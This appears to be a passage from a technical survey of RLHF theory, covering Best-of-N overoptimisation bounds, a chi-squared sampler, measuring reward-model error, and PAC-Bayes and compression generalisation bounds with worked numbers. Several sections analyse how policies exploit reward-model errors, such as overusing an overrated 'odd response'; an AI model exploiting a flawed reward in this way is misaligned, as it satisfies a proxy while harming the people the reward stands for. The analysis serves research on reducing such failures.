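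If the coverage coefficient is 10, the reward error is 0.0001, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and all constants are 1, the logarithm is about 4.6.

| Draws $N$ | Loss from too few draws | Loss from reward mistakes | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 8,192 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The bound is lowest near $N=440$, at about 0.31, and is almost vacuous at both ends of the table. The rise at large $N$ is overoptimisation. Best-of-N picks the odd response described earlier whenever it is among the draws, which happens about 10% of the time with 100 draws and 63% with 1,000.

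A better proof couldn't remove this rise, because Huang and colleagues construct problems on which the regret of Best-of-N grows like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that for every $N$ there is a problem with good coverage on which Best-of-N's regret is at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 0.046, compared with 0.01 for a method whose regret is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

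Best-of-N does better if the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most 10 for every response, not just on average. The first term then shrinks exponentially in $N$, so 46 draws are enough for a bound of about 0.08. This condition holds, for example, on a maths problem that the reference policy solves 10% of the time, if the comparison policy is the reference policy restricted to correct solutions. The ratio is then exactly 10 for every correct solution. For open-ended text, the largest ratio is usually far above the average.

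*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proves a similar bound for preferences that need not come from a reward. The loss is on the order of the preference model's error times this stricter coverage coefficient, with a matching lower bound.

### A sampler that more draws can't mislead

In Best-of-N, $N$ controls both how hard the method searches and how far it moves from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm that they call InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to sample from the policy

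$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy maximises the learned reward minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence $\tfrac12(C(\pi)-1)$.

The algorithm first draws $N$ responses and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through draws from the reference policy one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to the factor after $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ in the formula, and returns the first response it accepts. With $\beta=0.5$, the odd response's share rises from 0.1% to only 0.9%, compared with 75% under a KL penalty with the same $\beta$.

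The penalty works because it grows at least as fast as the damage that reward mistakes can do. For any policy,

$$\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}\le\tfrac12\beta\,C(\hat\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta},$$

since the geometric mean of two numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean. The chi-squared penalty already charges the policy for the first term on the right. If $\hat\pi$ is the exact maximiser, $C(\hat\pi)$ cancels and the regret is at most

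$$\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon^2}+\tfrac12\beta\,C(\pi^*)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The only coverage term left in the bound is that of the comparison policy, as with pessimism in the linear theorem. Choosing $\beta=\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C(\pi^*)}$ minimizes the bound, giving $2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\varepsilon^2}$.

In the worked case, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is about 0.03, a tenth of the best bound for Best-of-N. With the factor of 2, it is about 0.06. This matches the lower bound up to a constant, so no method that uses only the learned reward can do much better in the worst case.

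More draws don't weaken the guarantee, because the target policy depends on $\beta$ and not on $N$. They only bring the sample closer to that policy. But the sampler needs more draws to begin with, about 3,300 instead of 440 if the constants are 1. It also needs a value for $\beta$, and the best value depends on the reward error and the coverage coefficient, which are both unknown in practice.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version of Best-of-N, which picks higher-scoring responses with higher probability instead of always taking the top one. When overoptimisation occurs, this version does better than ordinary Best-of-N under some conditions.

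### Tests on maths problems

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (harder competition-style problems) and college maths and chemistry questions from MMLU. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used five small language models as reference policies and four reward models, the smallest of which, OASST, has 1.4 billion weights. They generated about 20,000 responses for each prompt and drew repeated subsamples from these.

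The table gives their GSM8K results with 8,192 draws for the smallest reward model and the largest, ARMO-RM. The numbers are percentage changes relative to the reference policy's accuracy, so −12% would lower an accuracy of 50% to 44%.

| Reference policy | OASST, Best-of-N | OASST, chi-squared sampler | ARMO-RM, Best-of-N | ARMO-RM, chi-squared sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
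| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST, choosing the best of 8,192 responses was worse than taking a single one at random. Accuracy rose with $N$ and then fell while the learned reward kept rising, as the bound predicts. Accuracy did not fall this way with the chi-squared sampler.

The comparison favours the sampler, though, because the sampler used the best value of $\beta$ while Best-of-N used a fixed, very large $N$. With a very large $\beta$, the sampler reduces to the reference policy, so a well-chosen $\beta$ should rarely do much harm. The gains of 0.9% and 0.3% are within one standard error of zero. Huang and colleagues report that Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ performs about as well as the sampler.

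They expected this, because the theory predicts that Best-of-N is already close to optimal when rewards are right-or-wrong. So the experiments support the prediction that too many draws can hurt, but they don't test the predicted advantage over a well-tuned Best-of-N. A small trial on open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval was too noisy to show a difference between the methods.

With ARMO-RM, Best-of-N was better on all four reference policies, even at 8,192 draws. The score distributions for one GSM8K prompt suggest why. The highest-scoring incorrect response scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so with enough draws Best-of-N always picks a correct answer. ARMO-RM's scores for that prompt also contain errors, but not among the highest-scoring responses, from which Best-of-N selects. A bound based on average squared error doesn't reflect whether a reward model's worst errors are among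 those responses.

### Three sources of error in a trained policy

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the same inequality to a policy whose weights have changed. They bound the gap between a trained policy's true penalised value and its measured value, which is the average learned reward minus the KL penalty on $n$ new prompts with $K$ responses to each. This isn't a regret bound, because it doesn't compare the policy with a better one.

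The KL penalty matters here because developers estimate it from samples. For each response they compute the log ratio $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, whose average under the policy is the KL divergence. A few responses can have extreme log ratios that make the estimate unstable, so developers often clip $\ell$ to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

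$$(1+2\beta\tau)\,a+\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}+\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big],\qquad a=\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks with more prompts. The second is reward shift, which comes from using the reward model on responses unlike its training data. Here $C$ also covers differences between the prompts whose responses people judged and those the policy will face. The third is the bias from clipping, which doesn't shrink with more prompts.

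With 10,000 prompts, one response per prompt, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sampling error is at most 0.06. With the coverage and reward error from the worked case, reward shift adds 0.03. If 1% of responses have log ratios that exceed the threshold by 10 on average, clipping adds 0.01.

A developer who tests several checkpoints on the same prompts and keeps the best one needs a slightly larger bound. With 100 checkpoints, the sampling part rises only from 0.06 to about 0.09, because it depends on the number of checkpoints only through its logarithm. The reward-shift part also has to cover the chosen checkpoint.

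Tang and colleagues derive a rule for the clipping threshold from the bound. Raising $\tau$ increases the sampling term and reduces the clipping bias, and the two effects balance when the fraction of clipped responses equals $2a$. For 10,000 prompts, the rule clips the most extreme 6% of log ratios, and for 1,000 prompts, 19%. The rule minimises an upper bound, which may not minimise the actual error, and Tang and colleagues describe choosing $\tau$ from the same data as a heuristic.

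They also give advice on dividing a budget between prompts and responses. If every response costs the same, the developer should use one response per prompt and spend the budget on more prompts. If processing a new prompt costs more than generating a response, the best number of responses per prompt is the ratio of prompt cost to response cost, raised to the power of 2/3. For example, a prompt that costs eight times as much as a response would justify four responses.

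The advice on preference labels is only qualitative. More labels can reduce the reward error, and labeling responses closer to the trained policy's can improve coverage. Tang and colleagues derive no rule for how many labels to collect, which would require a theory of how the reward model learns.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, point out that earlier work mostly takes the reward model as given, and they study how many comparisons a given amount of optimisation requires. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $s$. If $m$ of the comparisons are relevant to a typical prompt and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $k$, the gain in true reward is at most

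$$s\sqrt{2\min\{k,\ \log(1+2m)\}}.$$

With 300 relevant comparisons the limit is 3.6 standard deviations, and with 3,000 it is 4.2. Raising the KL divergence much above $\log(1+2m)$, which is 6.4 for 300 comparisons and 8.7 for 3,000, brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

If rewards are independent, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, which seems far too pessimistic for a neural network. The predicted shape still fitted well when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-weight reward model. Their formula had an $R^2$ of 97% to 99% and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons. This supports the claim that extra comparisons have sharply diminishing returns, at least when a reward model labels them instead of people.

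### Can anyone measure the reward error?

One objection to all these guarantees is that $\varepsilon^2$ compares the learned reward with a true reward that nobody observes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise labels typically don't reveal the true reward. If developers can't measure $\varepsilon^2$, they can't calculate the bound, whatever its form.

Held-out comparisons measure how often the reward model predicts a person's choice and how much probability it gave to the choices people made, but neither measure separates the model's mistakes from people's inconsistency. Suppose a reward model predicts 50% for every pair and is right half the time. The model is perfect if people have no preferences, but people may instead have strong preferences that it misses completely. With one label per pair, both cases can produce the same accuracy and likelihood.

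Collecting two independent labels for each pair can separate them. In the first case the two labels agree half the time, and in the second almost always. More generally, let $A$ and $B$ be 1 if the first and second person choose the first response, let $p^*$ be the true chance of that choice, and let $\hat p$ be the model's prediction. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[(A-\hat p)(B-\hat p)\big]=(p^*-\hat p)^2,$$

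so averaging this product over many pairs estimates the mean squared error in the predicted probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model converts an error in probability into an error in the reward gap, and regret depends only on gaps.

The reward error is therefore measurable in principle, but not at the level in the worked case. A reward error of 0.0001 means a mean squared error of at most 0.0000125 in the predicted probabilities. The product above has a standard deviation of about 0.25 for a pair on which people are evenly split. To reduce the standard error to 0.0000125, a developer would need about 400 million pairs with two labels each. With a hundred labels per pair, about 8 million labels in total would be enough.

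A reward error $\varepsilon^2$ of 0.01 is much easier to detect, since about 40,000 pairs with two labels each give the same relative precision. But with a coverage coefficient of 10, that error makes $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ about 0.32, nearly a third of the largest possible loss. Errors small enough to give strong guarantees are too small for developers to realistically check.

When rewards span a wide range, a small error in the preference probability can correspond to a large error in the reward gap, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large gaps. At a gap of 5, the squared error in the gap is about 23,000 times the squared error in the probability.

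A developer who only wants to know whether training helped can avoid the change of measure by having people compare the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's. The trained policy's win rate estimates the improvement directly, without $\varepsilon^2$ or $C$. It doesn't show how much better another policy could have been, so it doesn't estimate regret.

### Mistakes that an average hides

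Rare mistakes are also hard to measure. If the reference policy gave the odd response only once in a million, it would add 0.000025 to the reward error. A test set of 100,000 pairs would have an 18% chance of containing it, so most developers would miss the mistake. A KL-regularised policy with $\beta=0.25$ would still give the response about 90% of the time.

The change of measure remains valid here because the policy's coverage coefficient is finite, at about 800,000. But estimating $\varepsilon^2$ from a sample and then multiplying the estimate by such a large number does not work.

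*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that when rewards have no upper limit, the result of optimising them depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones aren't rare enough, some policies can score arbitrarily well even after the KL penalty while their true reward stays about the same as the reference policy's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimising with a KL penalty raises the true reward. The theorems of Huang and colleagues exclude unlimited errors by capping rewards, but a cap of 5 or 10 still allows a large error on a one-in-a-million response.

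It also matters whether the reward model overrates or underrates a response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy-gradient training for a simple class of policies. Underrating a bad response usually does no harm, because training moves the policy away from it anyway. Underrating a mediocre response can even help. If the policy already gives a mediocre response much more often than the best one, training on the true reward can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time, and a low score steers the policy away from it. Even in these cases, squared error counts underrating a response as equally bad as overrating it by the same amount.

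### Counting wrong rankings instead

Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that squared error is the wrong measure of a reward model's error. Block also worked on the earlier analysis with Huang. Doubling all the learned rewards changes the squared error but not which response Best-of-N picks. If people only compare responses, it is also unclear whether there is a true numerical reward beyond the ranking.

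They instead measure the reward model's error as the chance that the learned and true rewards rank two reference responses differently. A tie under only one of the rewards counts as half a disagreement. They also replace the expected reward with the win rate, the chance that a response beats one from the reference policy. By these measures, Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared sampler can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative.

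The reversal makes sense because rare, excellent responses can affect expected reward much more than win rate. If one response in a thousand is far better than the rest, missing it can greatly reduce expected reward but lowers win rate only a little, since an ordinary good response already beats most of what the reference policy generates.

Best-of-N can still overoptimise under the new standard, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing $N$ responses and returning a random one from the top $1/M$ by learned reward. With $N=1{,}000$ and $M=10$, an odd response that appears once in a thousand draws is one of about a hundred candidates, so the method returns it about 1% of the time. Raising $N$ doesn't increase that risk.

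Whether this answers the objection about measurement depends on what developers want to guarantee. Ranking errors are closer to what people's labels show, although a single label can go against a person's usual preference. But Sriraman and Block prove that a small ranking error does not, in general, bound the loss of expected reward. If a few answers are dangerous rather than just worse, a guarantee about win rate could miss most of the harm.

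Ranking accuracy is also only a moderate guide to regret in experiments. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards. Across these pairs, the rank correlation between the learned reward's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for Best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could have quite different regret.

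Testing on responses from the policy's own starting model raised the correlation for PPO slightly, to 0.65, but lowered it for Best-of-N to 0.64. The choice of which responses to compare mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred response ranked near the top and the rejected one in the middle, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards top-ranked responses. Shang and colleagues weighted ranking mistakes by how much they were expected to harm training. The weighted measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

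## The view that the bounds are too loose to describe practical models

The guarantees in the previous section take the reward model's error as given. Using them to predict a particular system's behaviour requires a proof that this error is small. The standard proof compares the number of functions a network can express with the number of comparisons in the data. Sceptics object that the resulting bounds are far too large to rule anything out for networks of practical size.

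### Counting the weights

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a simple version of such a bound. The learner chooses from $M$ models, one of which predicts people's choices correctly, and picks the one with the highest likelihood on $n$ comparisons. Let $p^*$ be the true probability that a person prefers the first response and $\hat p$ the chosen model's prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\frac{4\log(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

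With $n$ comparisons, a model whose mean squared error is at least $\varepsilon$ fits the data as well as the correct model or better with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon/4}$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is about one in 72 billion. The probability that at least one of $M$ such models fits that well is at most $M$ times the bound, so 10,000 comparisons are enough to rule them all out from a list of about 3.6 billion models, with failure probability at most $\delta=0.05$.

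A neural network's list is much longer. A network with $p$ weights of 16 bits each has $2^{16p}$ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of this number is about $11.1p$. The table shows the result for a million comparisons. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while keeping the original network fixed.

| Trained weights | $\log M$ | $\log M/n$ | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
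| 7 billion (a whole network) | $7.8\times10^{10}$ | 77,600 | 279 |
| 10 million (an adapter) | $1.1\times10^{8}$ | 111 | 10.5 |
| 4,096 (a final linear layer) | 45,400 | 0.045 | 0.21 |

Apart from a factor of 2, the last column bounds the typical error in the predicted probability. That error can't exceed 1, so the first two bounds are vacuous. Reducing the bound of 279 to 1 would take 78 billion comparisons. With a million comparisons, the bound guarantees a typical error of at most 0.1 only if the learner trains no more than about 225 weights.

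The linear layer's bound is informative about probabilities, but regret depends on rewards. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the flatness of the sigmoid can make the error in the reward gap about $e^{2R_{\max}}$ times larger than the error in the probability. For $R_{\max}=3$ this factor is about 403, which raises the bound from 0.21 to 86. The learned and true gaps can differ by at most 12, so this bound is vacuous too. In the theorem for linear rewards, each weight counts for about 1 instead of 11, but the same exponential factor appears.

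Theorists who work on these bounds agree that they are loose. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) write that classical bounds on the weights of large language models are often vacuous, largely because the models have so many weights.

The sceptics have two arguments besides the size of the numbers. First, the number of possible weight settings doesn't depend on what people prefer. If every label were random, a network with 7 billion weights could probably memorise a million labels and would then predict new choices very badly. A bound that uses only the size of the class must also hold in this case, so a cleverer proof can't make it small.

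Second, counting weights suggests that a network with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many comparisons. In practice, larger models often do better with the same data. If so, the number of weights is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise, regardless of the bound's numerical value.

### Good performance with a vacuous bound

A bound is an upper limit on the error, and the actual error can be anywhere below it. A vacuous bound therefore doesn't show that a model generalises badly.

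Madras and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, classify online comments using the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" The model misclassified 14.5% of new comments, while the bound on its error rate was 197.7%. A different choice in the proof gave a bound of 149.7%, although the prompt's error rate on new comments did not change.

So the weight-counting calculation shows that this method of proof can't explain why reward models succeed when they do, but it doesn't predict that they will fail. The natural response is to look for a method that takes into account the particular model that training produced.

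### Charging for what training changed

PAC-Bayes bounds do this. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to a prior distribution over models. For errors between 0 and 1, the simplest version has four steps:

1. Before seeing the data, give each model $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, with a total of at most 1.
2. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its true error exceeds its average error on $m$ examples by more than $t$. This chance is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$.
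3. Allow each model a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. Setting $e^{-2mt^2}$ equal to this gives $t=\sqrt{(\log(1/P(h))+\log(1/\delta))/(2m)}$.
4. The failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds for all models at once, including the one that training selects.

With equal prior probabilities for $M$ models, $\log(1/P(h))$ is $\log M$, so the bound depends on the number of weights, as before. A better prior gives more probability to the models that training is likely to produce. The two bounds for the hate-speech prompt differ mainly because the smaller one used a better prior. The larger bound used a language model's ordinary probability for the text of the prompt, and the smaller one used the model's probability for that text given a description of the task.

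Madras and colleagues also searched for prompts that minimise the bound. The prompt with the lowest bound, 0.468, had an error of 13.1% on the training comments and 11.2% on new ones. A prompt optimised only for accuracy had a bound of 1.63, with an error of 8.7% on the training comments and 14.1% on new ones. This is some evidence that the prior probability in the bound matters in practice, though it comes from one small task.

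If weights can take any real value, a continuous prior gives each exact setting a probability of zero, and $\log(1/P(h))$ is infinite. Theorists then bound the average error over a distribution $Q$ of models and replace $\log(1/P(h))$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. The resulting bound depends heavily on $Q$ and $P$. Tang and colleagues use this version to extend their bound to policies chosen by stochastic gradient descent, and model the end of training as random movement around an optimum. If that movement is a tenth as wide as the prior in every direction, each weight adds about 1.8 to the divergence, even if training has not changed its average value. With 7 billion weights, 10,000 prompts and rewards between 0 and 1, the square root in the bound is about 800.

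The divergence is much smaller if $Q$ and $P$ have the same variance. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) centres the prior on weights learned from other users and topics. The divergence is then the squared distance that the weights move, divided by twice the variance, so weights that don't move add nothing to it. But the method adapts a model to a user from only a handful of examples. With five examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is at least 0.69 above the measured loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if no weight moves.

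Wang and colleagues take the idea for a training penalty from the bound, rather than using it as a guarantee. The penalty keeps the weights near their starting point and gets weaker as examples accumulate. They report clear gains over other personalisation methods, but their system also adds a user profile and information about the topic, so the results don't show how much the theory contributed.

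### Short descriptions of language models

A prior can also be chosen by compressing the model. If a code can describe a model in $C$ bits, the prior can give it a probability of about $2^{-C}$, and $\log(1/P(h))$ is then about $0.69\,C$. A model with a short description gets a small bound, however many weights it has. Storing every weight separately takes 16 bits per weight, which gives the earlier count again.

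*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, covering models with up to about 800 million weights. Larger models had shorter descriptions relative to how well they fitted the data, and therefore better bounds. This answers the sceptics' second argument, because description length, unlike the number of weights, can predict that larger models generalise better.

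*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the compressed models behind these bounds wrote ungrammatical text, which makes it unclear what the bounds imply about better models. It treats each token, rather than each document, as a data point and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. Both papers are about predicting text in pretraining, not about learning from rewards.

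### Computed bounds for answers that a program can check

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed the first such bounds for reinforcement learning on a language model with billions of weights. In this kind of training, a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

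They began with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and charged only for the difference between it and the trained model. An ordinary adapter was still far too large, so they compressed the change in three stages:

1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary adapter, which was free to explore.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token. The student used TinyLoRA, which builds each change to the network from fixed random matrices and a few trained numbers. With 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, training set 3,984 numbers in total.
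3. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values and compressed the resulting list.

Only the student's description counts towards the bound, not the teacher's, because PAC-Bayes allows any method of finding the final model. The student's description was between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long, or at most about a kilobyte.

Sampling adds a difficulty that pretraining bounds don't have, because the same model can answer a problem correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Zhu, Alur and Kang handle this by drawing random noise for every possible token in advance. At each step, the model writes the token whose score plus noise is highest. With the right noise distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling, but each answer is a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the model.

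The gap between measured and true accuracy then has two parts. One comes from having only $m$ training problems, and the other from having only $k$ sampled answers to each. A third part arises because they measured accuracy on a random sample of $m_0=4{,}096$ training problems, with 64 answers to each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

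$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+2\log C+\log(3/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\delta)}{2m_0}}.$$

The table gives the value of each part for $\delta=0.05$, in percentage points.

| Task | Training problems | Bits | Finite problems | Finite answers | Subsampling | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
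| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

This matches the gap of 6 to 11 points that Zhu, Alur and Kang report between the bound and the student's measured accuracy. The bounds are also 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the original model, so they prove that training improved performance on new problems of the same kind. Most of the gap comes from the finite number of problems. The database task has the longest description but the smallest gap, because it has over five times as many problems as mathematics.

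For the database task, they also bound the average of the reward used in training, which is $-1$ for a malformed query, 0 for a wrong one and 1 for a correct one. They report a bound of 0.56, a measured value of 0.64 and a value of 0.04 for the original model. This reward has twice the range, so the gap between the measured value and the bound should double to about 0.12, which would put the bound at about 0.52. The corrected bound is still far above the original model's 0.04.

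The result depends on extreme compression, with students that are on average 14,796 times more compressible than their teachers. If the mathematics student's description were that much longer, the first part of the gap would be about 930 percentage points instead of 7.7. Ordinary adapters on the same model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. Training the 3,984 numbers directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

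Compression also reduces accuracy. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' performance, and outside the database task they lost 6 to 11 points. A developer would probably prefer to release the teacher, which has no useful bound. Zhu, Alur and Kang add that deployed models are often far larger than 4 billion weights, and nobody has shown that they can be compressed this much without losing reward.

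The proof also requires the original model to be independent of the training problems. The mathematics problems come from a public collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026, so its developers may have trained it on some of them. If they did, the 95% guarantee doesn't strictly hold.

Testing a model on new problems is a simpler way to certify it and gives a tighter bound. Zhu, Alur and Kang prove a second bound for problems that played no part in training. It has no compression term, so it works equally well for the teacher. With 4,096 new problems and 64 answers to each, the gap is only 2.4 points. The compression bound is mainly useful as an explanation. It shows that a change of about a kilobyte is enough for most of the improvement, and that such a small change can't have memorised hundreds of thousands of problems.

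### The missing error in the reward

These bounds counter the sceptics' claim that no guarantee for a large language model's policy can be numerically useful. But they don't cover RLHF, because the reward comes from a checker instead of a model fitted to people's choices. The checker can also be wrong, for instance when a faulty program passes every test, and the theorem doesn't account for such errors because it defines the reward as the checker's verdict.

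If a developer replaced the checker with a learned reward model and compressed the policy in the same way, the bound would guarantee a high average *learned* reward on new prompts. The earlier policy that overuses the odd response has an average learned reward 3 above that of an ordinary response, but its average true reward is 0.75 below. A compression bound could confirm the first number almost exactly without revealing the second. In the decomposition by Tang and colleagues, it controls the sampling error but not the reward shift.

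A complete guarantee would therefore also need a bound on the reward model's error. A literature search found no numerically evaluated PAC-Bayes bound for a preference reward model.

### Bounds for reward models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, come closest, with a PAC-Bayes bound for a reward model trained on comparisons. Their model turns the prompt into random weights on objectives such as honesty and helpfulness, and each response into random features. It then computes the score from these hidden variables alone. Let $\mathcal R$ be the chance that the model ranks a new pair wrongly and $\hat{\mathcal R}$ its error on $N$ training pairs. The bound is

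$$\mathcal R\le\hat{\mathcal R}+\sqrt{\frac{N\bar\kappa+\log(1/\delta)+\tfrac52\log N+8}{2N-1}},$$

where $\bar\kappa$ is the average KL divergence, per comparison, between the distribution of the hidden variables and a fixed prior.

In the bounds above, the term for a model's complexity is counted once and spread over all the data. Here every comparison adds to that term, so more data don't reduce the penalty below $\sqrt{\bar\kappa/2}$. The penalty is about 0.5 for $\bar\kappa=0.5$ and reaches 1 for $\bar\kappa=2$.

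This bound on the error always exceeds $\tfrac12$, the error rate of a coin flip. If the hidden variables followed the prior, the features of both responses would have the same distribution, and the model would rank pairs correctly at most half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $\kappa$ can raise the probability of a correct ranking by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. The training error is therefore at least $\tfrac12-\sqrt{\bar\kappa/2}$. The penalty is larger than $\sqrt{\bar\kappa/2}$, so the training error plus the penalty is more than $\tfrac12$.

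The divergence also covers only the hidden variables. The bound has no penalty term for the weights of the networks that produce them, although training fits those weights to the same comparisons.

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that their bound is tighter than one for an ordinary reward model, but they don't calculate either bound. They report that their method reached 92.4% accuracy on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. This is evidence that the method predicts GPT-4's ratings better, but the bound can't explain the improvement because it doesn't rule out an error of 50%.

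Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, bound the error of a different kind of reward model, which scores the steps of a mathematical solution and learns from steps labelled good or bad. They acknowledge that the prior probability in their bound is rarely known, and replace it with a term that grows with the number of non-zero weights. They don't calculate the resulting bound either. Even in the sparsest of their five models, only 2.9% of the 7.1 billion weights are close to zero. With 800,000 labelled steps and an unspecified constant set to 1, the bound would be about 310, for an error that lies between 0 and 1.

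Song and colleagues still found that sparser models had lower test errors, and that a search procedure given the sparsity figure solved 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points more problems on a standard mathematics test. This could mean sparsity matters even though the bound is vacuous. But with only five reward models, the figure may just have helped the procedure tell them apart.

The method of Zhu, Alur and Kang could in principle give a non-vacuous bound for a preference reward model. Suppose a reward model had a description as short as that of their mathematics student model and predicted 72.4% of its training comparisons correctly, the accuracy Ouyang and colleagues measured when predicting the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on. The bound would then guarantee an accuracy on new pairs of about 52% with 64,000 comparisons, barely better than chance, and about 67% with a million.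 Whether a reward model can be that accurate when compressed that much is unknown.

A developer who only wants to guarantee a reward model's accuracy doesn't need compression, because testing the model on 10,000 new comparisons measures its accuracy to within 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the model's size. But the guarantees from compression and from testing apply only to pairs drawn in the same way as the data, not to the responses that the trained policy will write.

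## Whether learned features recover what people prefer

Most of the theorems assume that the true reward is a simple function of features that the network computes, which lets them guarantee more than a test on similar pairs can. For a deep reward model, this means that training must leave the network close to a linear model on some set of features, and that those features must capture what people care about. The evidence supports the first condition fairly well and the second poorly. It therefore favours treating a reward model as a black box with some error over assuming realisability.

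### A frozen network with a trained last layer

If the language model is frozen and only the final layer is trained, the features are fixed and known, as the linear theorem requires. It is still unknown whether any weighted sum of these features equals the true reward.

In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) also assume that only $k$ of the $d$ weights in the true reward are nonzero. The best achievable squared error on the compared pairs then falls from order $d/n$ to order $k\log(d/k)/n$. Reaching that rate exactly could require searching every set of $k$ features, but penalizing the weights' absolute values comes close if the features aren't too strongly correlated.

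The penalty was tested on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features, using human comparisons of machine-written replies. It kept 92 features (about 4.5%) with 800 comparisons and 154 (about 7.5%) with 3,200. Accuracy on new pairs was at least 3% higher than without the penalty. If the true reward depends on $k = 154$ of the $d = 2{,}048$ features, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 400, a fifth of $d$. This gives some support to the hope that only a few directions matter. However, the number of features kept was still growing with the number of comparisons $n$, partly because the penalty gets weaker as $n$ grows, so the true reward may depend slightly on many more.

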